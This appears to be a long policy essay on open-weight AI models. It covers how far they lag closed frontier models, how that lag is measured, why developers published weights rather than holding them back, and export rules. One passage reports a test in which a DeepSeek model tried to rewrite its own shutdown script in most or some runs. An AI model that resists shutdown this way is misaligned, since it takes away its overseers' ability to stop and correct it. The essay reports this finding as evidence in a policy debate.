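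Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot has also sold access to its models for a short time before publishing the weights. It announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on the 27th. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service on 23 October, and the company released the weights twelve days later.

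K3.1 Pro came closer to the top than any open-weight model since Llama 3.1 405B, at least on one popular ranking. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the model's first day, that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

The licences of these models hardly mention harm. The main condition Moonshot added to the licence for Kimi K2 in 2025 required a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue from a product based on the model to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

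Not every developer that publishes weights publishes its best ones, and some have changed course more than once.

- **Alibaba** kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026, while publishing smaller Qwen models. By July 2026 the flagship was Qwen3.7-Max, from the same Max line.
- **Meta** published the weights of both Llama 4 models in 2025. It kept Muse Spark closed when it launched that model in April 2026, but a version called Muse Spark Open is available for download.
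- **Mistral** published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for non-commercial use only, and kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025. Mistral Large 4 has open weights.

The status of Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 comes from a comparison by Amazon (2026), which published its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo leads the American open-weight models and is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. But Amazon reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro, 65 to 59, on a set of tasks from its own businesses. Amazon chose the tasks and may understand them better than Moonshot does, so the result is weak evidence that the lead has returned to the United States.

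### How to measure the distance to the frontier

"Four months behind" usually means that the best open-weight models now match what closed models could do four months ago. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The forward-looking gap is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. People who worry about a new closed model want to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until open-weight models catch up.

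The two can differ a good deal. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would need eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The eleven-month figure comes from extending trend lines, so it is much less certain.

Any such estimate needs a single scale on which to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's index borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as having one overall capability and each test as having a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

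1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the formula gives 50 percent. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. A model can therefore get a rating without taking every test, and a good result on a hard test counts for more than one on an easy test.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, it recalculated the index many times with random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials. The average gap was four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score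 outright.

The stricter figure fits better with the gap in points. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier, which has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points take almost seven months. The headline figure of four months is on the low side because uncertainty was resolved in favor of open-weight models.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared one Chinese model with earlier American ones in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It used 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model must break into step by step.

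| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
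| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far an open model trails the frontier depend on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's, according to the same writer in the same month. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is very good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index also includes hard mathematics, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 regards the first index as a measure of everyday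 usefulness and the second as a measure of general ability, which seems sensible.

The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can matter just as much. Epoch AI found that Llama 3.1 405B had no lag in the summer of 2024, while Raschka puts its lag at 71 days. They largely agree about the model itself, but Raschka counts back to the first day any closed model had reached the same score, which was when GPT-4o came out in May. Epoch AI checks whether the best closed model was clearly better, and in July it wasn't, because closed models had barely improved since May.

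The lag also depends on the date when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, then drops suddenly. K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between its release and 3 December, although the model had not got any worse.

Estimates differ on whether open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Barry's figure for hacking is longer than Epoch AI's general one, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on hacking than overall. One reason may be that tests differ in how much weight they give to long attacks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did well on separate skills but fell further behind when it had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. AISI treats the simulated-network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and it notes that they lack the active defenders a real company would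 have.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. On hacking, it shrank from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, but the earlier figure had a margin of error from about one month to five, and the two studies used somewhat different methods. The earlier figure was also an average of lags that varied widely, with open-weight models taking about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

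Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new way to improve its models and narrowing as the others work out what it did. They calculate that open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first model that can work reliably as an agent. They conclude that the time halves with each cycle. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. With only three cycles, the choice of one starting model greatly affects the trend, so their account of how followers catch up is more convincing than their claim that the time halves.

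### Private tests

When a test's questions are public, developers may train their models on similar tasks, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident. If this happens more with open-weight models, public tests will make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

There is fairly good evidence of this. In spring 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to six months behind on public tests, but about eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Epoch AI warns that its own figures may understate the gap for this reason. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, names two unfamiliar tests on which open-weight models do very badly, though he adds that they do surprisingly well on many others. He thinks Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to public tests because they want to appear right behind the leaders, but that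 it would be naive to explain away their results this way.

Amazon's comparison shows how large the effect can be. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 78 and beat both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 71. On Amazon's private tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 59, Astra 81 and Opus 5.5 85. K3.1 Pro was still slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, so the private results place it somewhere between the two latest generations of closed models.

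Private tests have their own bias, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another host rather than the developer's own service. If that host has set up the model badly, the model will perform worse than it should, and the testers may not notice.

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Companies have often finished their best models months before releasing them. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until the company released Claude Fable 5 in June.

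The distance from open-weight models to the best models in existence is therefore larger than the published lag, perhaps by three months or more. Chinese developers also need time between finishing a model and releasing it, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the lag. scaling01 thinks that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could account for about a month of that difference, and suspects that they were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026. If so, K3 looked closer to the frontier partly because stronger American models had not been released.

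In a contest between companies or countries, the distance that matters is the one to the unreleased models. For misuse, the published lag is a reasonable guide to when a capability will be available without a developer's controls. AISI describes that lag as time for defenders to prepare. Only defenders who get early access to an unreleased model have longer than the published lag.

### Who uses open-weight models

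Nobody can count how many people use open-weight models, so the available figures come from companies that host the models and from surveys.

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to whichever model they choose. In August 2026 eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla. That month DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models and prices, so they are probably keener on cheap open-weight models than most. These figures don't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or people who use ChatGPT at home.

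Use of open-weight models appears to be substantial outside OpenRouter as well. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August, Fireworks, an American company that mainly hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI had handled for developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had presumably grown by August.

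Price is one attraction of open-weight models. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A developer who needs a task done a million times may well accept a model a few months out of date to save money.

In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach the stage where customers depend on them. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools more than the models, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own tests.

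## Why did developers of open-weight models not adopt restraint?

By 2026 companies were giving away models that had cost them a great deal to train. When they delayed a release on safety grounds, the delay was short, like the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. There are five main explanations:

- AI developers had no gatekeeper comparable to a journal or a public funder.
- So many groups could build similar models that one group's restraint achieved little.
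- Publishing weights was good for business.
- The warnings about GPT-2 looked exaggerated once nothing terrible had happened.
- Developers sincerely thought that openness was safer and fairer.

These explanations can all be true. Comparing AI with bird flu research and cryptography partly tests them, because any factor that explains AI's openness should be missing or weaker where people held back.

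| | Bird flu research | Cryptography | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Two groups had the result in 2011 | A few dozen researchers around 1980, and companies in many countries by the 1990s | More than five groups had copied GPT-2 by August 2019, and at least eight companies published large models in 2025 and 2026 |
| Gatekeepers | Two journals, a public funder and an advisory board | Weak ones for papers, export licences for products | None that every developer had to get past |
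| Cost of reproduction | A containment laboratory and trained staff | Very little for anyone who could read the paper and write a program | High for training a frontier model, almost nothing for copying published weights |
| Commercial value | Little, though publication brought scientific credit | Little for papers, a lot for products | High |
| Visibility of harm | High for an outbreak, though people might dispute its origin | Low, because intelligence agencies keep their losses secret | Low for propaganda and fraud, higher for a large cyberattack |

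The fields differ in every row of the table, so three cases can't show which difference mattered most. Comparing AI developers with one another is more helpful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed in the same years that DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs.

### Nobody could make developers wait

In the bird flu dispute, journals and a public funder could ask the researchers to wait and expect them to listen. A company that trains a language model usually pays for the work itself and doesn't need a journal to release it. DeepSeek, for example, got all its money from its founder's hedge fund, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and did not raise outside capital until 2026. Such a company can post its weights online as soon as it decides to.

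If restraint depends on gatekeepers, authors should hold back results when somebody can make them and publish otherwise. The bird flu case fits this well, and so does an episode in cryptography that Wallerstein describes. In December 1980 the NSF gave a grant to Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, on the new condition that he report any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording and was strong enough to bargain over the terms, and the NSF negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant.

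AI lacked gatekeepers partly because the organisations that could have filled the role did not want it. Google supplied the computing power for Leahy's and the Brown University students' copies of GPT-2, and EleutherAI's volunteers also relied on donated computing. The donors could have asked for a review before publication, much as the NSF did. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of published weights, could have set conditions for hosting them, but it had led the project that released BLOOM and was unlikely to discourage others from releasing their models.

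Developers were able to publish their models' weights because there were no gatekeepers to stop them. That doesn't explain why they wanted to, since OpenAI could also have posted GPT-3's weights and chose not to.

### Someone else would have published anyway

EleutherAI made this argument most fully in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, written while the group was trying to reproduce GPT-3. It wrote that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build. EleutherAI named six large models that other organisations in the United States, China and South Korea had already trained, and cited an OpenAI estimate that rivals could copy the work within about six months. The group reasoned that if volunteers could do it in their free time on borrowed computers, any well-funded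 organisation could.

Leahy, who in 2019 had withheld a weak copy of GPT-2 to encourage a habit of caution, now took this view too. He told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that convincing digital content was getting cheaper to produce and that EleutherAI's choice to release or withhold a model would not meaningfully change this.

EleutherAI was right about well-funded organisations, but other people had to wait much longer than six months. The public could not download a model as large as GPT-3 until BLOOM came out in July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights therefore delayed access for anyone who could use a large model but not train one.

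Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. EleutherAI thought this group hardly mattered. It expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and assumed they could build their own models. Its argument depends heavily on these numbers, but it offered no evidence for them. If moderately skilled criminals do much of the harm, withholding weights for two years has some value.

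#### How the least cautious developer decides for everyone

Suppose that several developers can each build the same model, and that each decides separately whether to publish it. If any of them does, everyone has it. Say that each has a 10 percent chance of publishing, perhaps because it might underestimate the danger. With n developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^n.

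If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one releases it is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. The risk grows because more developers could make the mistake, even if none of them becomes more reckless. The one that makes it tends to be the one that worries least or gains most. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is less severe if developers share their evidence, because they are then less likely to make separate mistakes. If the model is harmless, having more developers is beneficial, since one overcautious developer can't keep it from the public.

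The number of other developers also affects what a careful developer should do. Suppose it thinks that publishing a model would do 100 units of harm and bring the company a benefit worth 20. If nobody else could publish, it should wait. With ten other developers, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes anyway, so waiting prevents only 35 units of harm on average, which is still more than the benefit of 20. With twenty others, waiting prevents only about 12, so the developer publishes even though it thinks the model's harm to the world is five times its benefit to the company.

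Once other developers expect this, their own restraint is worth less too. A field can therefore settle into a habit of waiting or publishing, even if everyone's opinion of the danger is the same in both cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This removes the self-fulfilling part of the problem, in which everyone publishes because they expect someone else to. But a company that follows the rule alone still loses its 20 units and may prevent very little. The rule is better as a reason to negotiate an agreement than as advice to one company, although there may be nothing to negotiate unless someone is willing to show restraint first.

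Restraint usually delays the spread of a capability only until the next developer publishes a similar model. If DeepSeek had withheld its March 2025 update to V3, Meta would still have published a nearly equal model twelve days later. Restraint matters much more when a developer is well ahead of everyone else who publishes weights.

Each release made it easier for others to publish the next one, so the number of capable developers grew. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Meta's Llama, and the Brown students had earlier used published parts of Grover and GPT-2. Developers who said that their rivals would catch up anyway were therefore helping them to do so.

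People also apply the argument to whole countries. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American open-weight models would not slow China down and would push the world towards Chinese models. Over the preceding year, 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face were of Chinese models, and people had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. This is a decent argument about influence. On misuse, it shows that American restraint alone would achieve little, not that a release is safe.

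#### DeepSeek's version of the argument

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy based on this reasoning. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare a model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones before it releases the weights. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

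- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model in the area concerned. DeepSeek can publish them under its standard procedures.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

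Comparing each model with whatever is available at the time sensibly puts most of the scrutiny on releases that would change what people can download. But it also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for DeepSeek. If a less careful company publishes a stronger model first, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer.

Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

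#### How AI compares with bird flu and cryptography

Only two groups held the bird flu result, so each could be fairly confident that its silence mattered. In cryptography, once the methods were public, foreign companies built their own products regardless of what American companies did. The number of capable groups is therefore consistent with what happened in all three cases. But its effect is hard to separate from that of gatekeepers, because research that needs an expensive laboratory tends to have both few capable groups and a funder who can set terms.

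### AI and the conditions of 1982

Wallerstein thought voluntary review worked in cryptography because the field was tiny, the NSA understood the papers, and few papers caused problems. AI meets these conditions better than one might expect.

AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in 1982, but perhaps a dozen companies decide whether to publish models near the frontier. That is fewer parties to persuade than the few dozen cryptographers of Wallerstein's day. However, most of those cryptographers worked with one another, while the AI companies are competitors. The strongest companies that publish weights are also mostly in China, and the American government is among those most worried about misuse.

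No government body could have examined GPT-2 as competently as the NSA examined a paper on codes. That had partly changed by 2026, when AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States could test frontier models for dangerous abilities. But MIT, which routinely sent its papers to the NSA, was in the same country as the agency. A Chinese company has little reason to show an unreleased model to AISI or CAISI.

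Most cryptography papers were harmless to the NSA, whereas nearly any strong general model can help with some kind of attack. But only a few releases a year give people who download weights anything they couldn't already get, so a reviewer could concentrate on those. Problems would be harder to fix in a model than in a paper. The NSA could ask an author for a small change and let the paper go ahead. A dangerous capability can't be removed from a set of weights as easily, so a reviewer would often have to ask the company to retrain the model or delay its release, while its rivals might be only weeks behind.

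Wallerstein also reported that people at the NSA worried commercial interest would bring more researchers into cryptography, making it more likely that a damaging breakthrough would slip through. In AI, commercial interest had already brought in more researchers before anyone tried to set up a review for weights.

### Publishing was good business

A company that gives away its weights can gain users, attract researchers, improve its reputation and make business harder for competitors who charge for theirs. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that as soon as Meta released Llama 3.1, doubters said the company had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the field.

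Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, openly gave business reasons for releasing Llama in his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He explained that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had with Apple's rules for its phone apps. These reasons are easier to believe than purely charitable ones because he had no need to invent them.

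The Chinese companies have business reasons of their own.

**Alibaba** sells cloud computing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) calls Qwen a funnel into that business, whose AI revenue helps to justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. The comparison suggests a commercial motive, since Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns money from the services that come with it.

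**Moonshot** sells access to its own models. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma mentions reports that the company's revenue from developers tripled after the release. K3 was also much better than its predecessors, so open weights probably don't explain all of the increase.

**DeepSeek** has explained its openness at greater length than the other developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. He believed DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that its researchers found it satisfying to see others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

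In 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and accounts of the meeting leaked. Liu (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, quotes him as saying that openness and making money do not conflict, because few customers can run a large model as cheaply as DeepSeek can. He aimed to earn back the price of a server in about ten months, which he considered a reasonable profit. DeepSeek did not respond when Liu asked it to confirm the transcript, but the economics are plausible. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's calculation from February 2025 that R1 could bring in $562,027 a day, a profit of 545 percent over the cost of running it. The calculation assumed that everyone paid full price, which many users did not, and left out the cost of developing the model.

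Liang also said that open source means giving up some profit in return for proud staff, a more united company and benefits to society, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks by the Chinese publication *elsewhere*. He considered it especially suitable for a company of DeepSeek's size. Giving up income to keep good researchers is still a business decision, although a longer-term one than most.

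#### What the business explanation predicts

If companies publish models mainly for money, we would expect them to do so when they are behind, when they sell something that goes with the model, or when the model is not their best. Most of the record fits this prediction. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, and both OpenAI and Alibaba have given away weaker models while keeping better ones closed. Amazon, which published Ergo, sells cloud computing. Nvidia promotes open models and sells the chips that run them.

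DeepSeek and Moonshot are partial exceptions, because they publish their best models. But they are behind the leading American developers, so they have not yet had to give away a model that customers could not get elsewhere.

The explanation also fits the older cases. Bird flu researchers received scientific credit through journals, which could make them wait for it. In cryptography, companies that wanted foreign sales had a reason to obey the export rules. In both cases, the rewards favoured restraint or at least gave somebody a means of enforcing it. An AI company benefits directly from downloads of its model, and it gets more attention the sooner it publishes.

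Money can't explain everyone, however. EleutherAI had nothing to sell, and neither did the Brown students or most of the thousand researchers behind BLOOM.

### The early warnings looked exaggerated

A developer who remembered that no widespread misuse had followed GPT-2 might well discount the next warning. In 2026, Marcus reacted to Anthropic's warnings in much the same way.

EleutherAI applied a version of the argument to GPT-3. The group was confident that models of that size could not end the world, because GPT-3 existed and no malicious AI had taken over. This is reasonable reasoning about catastrophe, but it is little help in judging the risk of fraud or propaganda. Those harms are hard to see, so the fact that nobody has noticed them is weaker evidence that they have not happened.

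The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. The Brown students and Salesforce published their models before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, when no one could know how that release would turn out. OpenAI, which knew better than anyone how little harm GPT-2 had done, later kept GPT-3 closed.

Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later defended the release of CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers, but argued that they were a reason for more openness so that researchers could guard against them. He may have changed his mind about the danger, but he favoured publication both times, so his estimate of the danger probably did not determine his position.

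In the older fields, restraint continued even without a disaster. The US government tightened its funding rules after the bird flu papers, although no pandemic had followed, and it kept strict export controls on encryption until 2000. In both cases, a government agency was responsible for guarding against the risk and kept doing so. No such institution backed OpenAI's warning, so it was easier to forget.

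New evidence can also revive concern. About a week before DeepSeek announced its policy, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in tests. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek had probably been writing its policy for longer than a week, so this result may not have prompted it. But the result illustrates why the company now plans to examine models without the provider's safeguards, since people who download the weights won't have them.

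Exaggerated warnings probably made restraint easier to dismiss. They are a poor explanation of why developers began to publish.

### Developers thought openness was safer and fairer

Some of the arguments for openness are good, though critics who look only for commercial motives tend to miss this. Developers who make the strongest arguments accept that models may become dangerous, and argue that this is why many people should be able to study them, defend against them and avoid depending on a few companies.

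#### Safety research needs the weights

EleutherAI thought that future dangerous systems might be larger versions of existing language models, so researchers should study these models while they were still fairly safe. Researchers need the weights to find out how a model works internally, and experiments on small models would not be enough because some abilities appear only in large ones. But the group would not release a model of unprecedented size, with a quadrillion weights, if it somehow obtained one, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

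Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the US Senate that the group's founders believed OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on such models' capabilities, failures and biases. Restraint did hinder this research, and it affected university researchers without their own computing budgets the most.

Developers can share weights only with researchers, but Grover's developers found vetting applicants slow, and LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week. A developer could instead let outsiders run experiments on its own computers. This protects the weights, but the developer still decides who may study what.

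The research argument fits EleutherAI much better than it fits most companies, because EleutherAI also published its training data, a large collection of text called the Pile. Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing" for releasing the weights of Mistral Large 3 but not the training data, which outsiders need to evaluate the model properly and check that it complies with the law. If companies mainly wanted to help researchers, they would presumably publish more of what researchers ask for, although fear of copyright lawsuits gives them another reason not to disclose their data.

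#### Hiding a weakness does not fix it

EleutherAI regarded restrictions on language models as close to "security theatre". It argued that a large company can easily sell a model through its own service and call that a contribution to safety, while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms continue to spread false information. The group wanted people to study these attacks and build defences.

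Many of those who published models in 2019 borrowed this reasoning from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think it works well there but applies poorly to AI. When a researcher reveals a flaw in a program, the maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. People's tendency to believe well-written lies also has no quick repair.

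They do not conclude that researchers should always withhold their work. A release can warn defenders or give them a tool, and whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how good the available defences are. The case for openness is stronger in hacking than in propaganda, because defenders can use a capable model to find flaws and repair them. DeepSeek mentions this defensive use in its policy, noting that security teams can run open-weight models on their own machines.

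#### Large institutions can keep attackers in check

Zuckerberg argued in his letter that open models should be safer because more people can inspect them. He expected governments and large companies to counter deliberate misuse, because if everyone has similar models, those with the most computing power can use them to stop smaller attackers. He doubted that secrecy would keep models from hostile states, because those states are good at spying and a model's weights fit on a small storage device.

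The point about theft is good, but it has the same limitation as EleutherAI's argument about well-funded actors. A state that can steal weights doesn't need anyone to publish them, but an ordinary criminal does. The argument about large institutions also assumes that they will use their advantage everywhere it is needed. A bank may well do so, but a small hospital with old software faces the same attackers with much less computing power, and it could be harmed while it waits for a larger institution to protect it.

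A year later Zuckerberg was more hesitant. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

#### A few companies should not control AI

Some developers defend open release on grounds of fairness in who holds power over the technology. When Mistral AI launched its first model, it wrote that an open approach was "necessary" and that community-backed development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias. It expected open models to overtake closed ones for most purposes, as had happened with some earlier kinds of software. EleutherAI wants to ensure that the ability to study these models is not limited to a handful of companies. DeepSeek describes its aim as "technological inclusivity".

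Publishing a model's weights makes its users less dependent on the developer. A closed developer can raise its prices, change what its model will discuss or cut off a whole country, leaving its customers little recourse. A university or government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the developer does later. This independence is valuable even if openness makes misuse somewhat worse, so a person could accept every warning in this debate and still favour publication.

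But fairness does not make a model safe. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* reported on how readily Mistral's first model helped with violent requests. Someone who regards any refusal as censorship may see that as a virtue, and some people who wanted AI to develop faster praised the release. In 2019, an article in The Gradient had objected to the almost universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself, and argued that whether access is good depends on what people use the AI for.

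According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek acknowledged in 2025 that sharing its models created a risk of misuse, and advised developers who built services on them to adopt safeguards similar to its own. The advice may help with careless developers, but it does nothing to stop people who want to remove the safeguards.

It is also unclear how much DeepSeek considered safety before its December 2026 policy. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's long meeting with investors that summer. He seems to have sincerely favored openness for the sake of science, his staff and Chinese technology, rather than because he thought it was safer.

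#### Belief in openness was not peculiar to AI

A belief in publishing can't by itself explain why AI turned out differently, because the bird flu researchers Fouchier and Kawaoka held it too, as did Davida in cryptography. Fouchier and Kawaoka still waited to publish because others were able to ask them to wait and they had reasons to agree.

### Telling money from conviction

EleutherAI is the best evidence that conviction alone can lead developers to release open-weight models. Its members worked in their free time, had no product to promote, and explained their reasons in some detail. But the open-weight models that came close to the frontier were expensive, and they came from companies that expected some return. Conviction explains the early releases fairly well, but commercial motives do more to explain why companies made such expensive models free.

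Neither principle nor being behind its competitors easily explains Meta's changes of course on its own. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, which it would not have done if Zuckerberg's letter had stated a firm principle. It was also still behind after Llama 4 disappointed, so if that were its only reason to publish, it should have kept publishing its best models. Meta may have hoped to earn more from its new models, or Zuckerberg may have become more worried about safety, as he said. Meta later offered Muse Spark Open for download, so it seems to decide case by case.

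DeepSeek's principles are almost impossible to separate from its commercial interests, because Liang says both favor openness. Outsiders therefore cannot see which the company would choose if they conflicted. He told investors that the company's vision requires openness and that openness is good for business. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported that he expected the strongest models would probably stay open.

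A lack of gatekeepers and the large number of capable groups made restraint hard to sustain, and the evidence for both is good. But both also applied to closed developers, so they don't explain why some developers released their weights unless those developers also had a motive. Among companies near the frontier, commercial interest best predicts which models they publish and which they keep closed. The disappointment over GPT-2 explains the least.

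A clearer test would come if DeepSeek or Moonshot built the most capable model in the world. Publishing the weights would then give competitors something they could not get elsewhere, and DeepSeek's policy would put the model in its strictest category. If the company withheld the weights, outsiders might still not know whether it did so to protect the public or its revenue.

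## Why have governments left published weights largely unrestricted?

By the end of 2026 the United States and the European Union had rules that affected advanced AI models, and China had drafted export controls on them. All three mostly exempted weights that anyone could already download. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two closed models, but it took no comparable action against competing open-weight models.

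### The exception for published information

The Commerce Department requires licences for many exports of software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules generally do not cover published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exempt authors who send a manuscript to a foreign journal for publication, whereas the Dutch government required Fouchier to get a licence to do this.

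Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share fit this definition fairly well. They fit less well when the licence has conditions, as Kimi K3's does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exception and a similar one in sanctions law reflect the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

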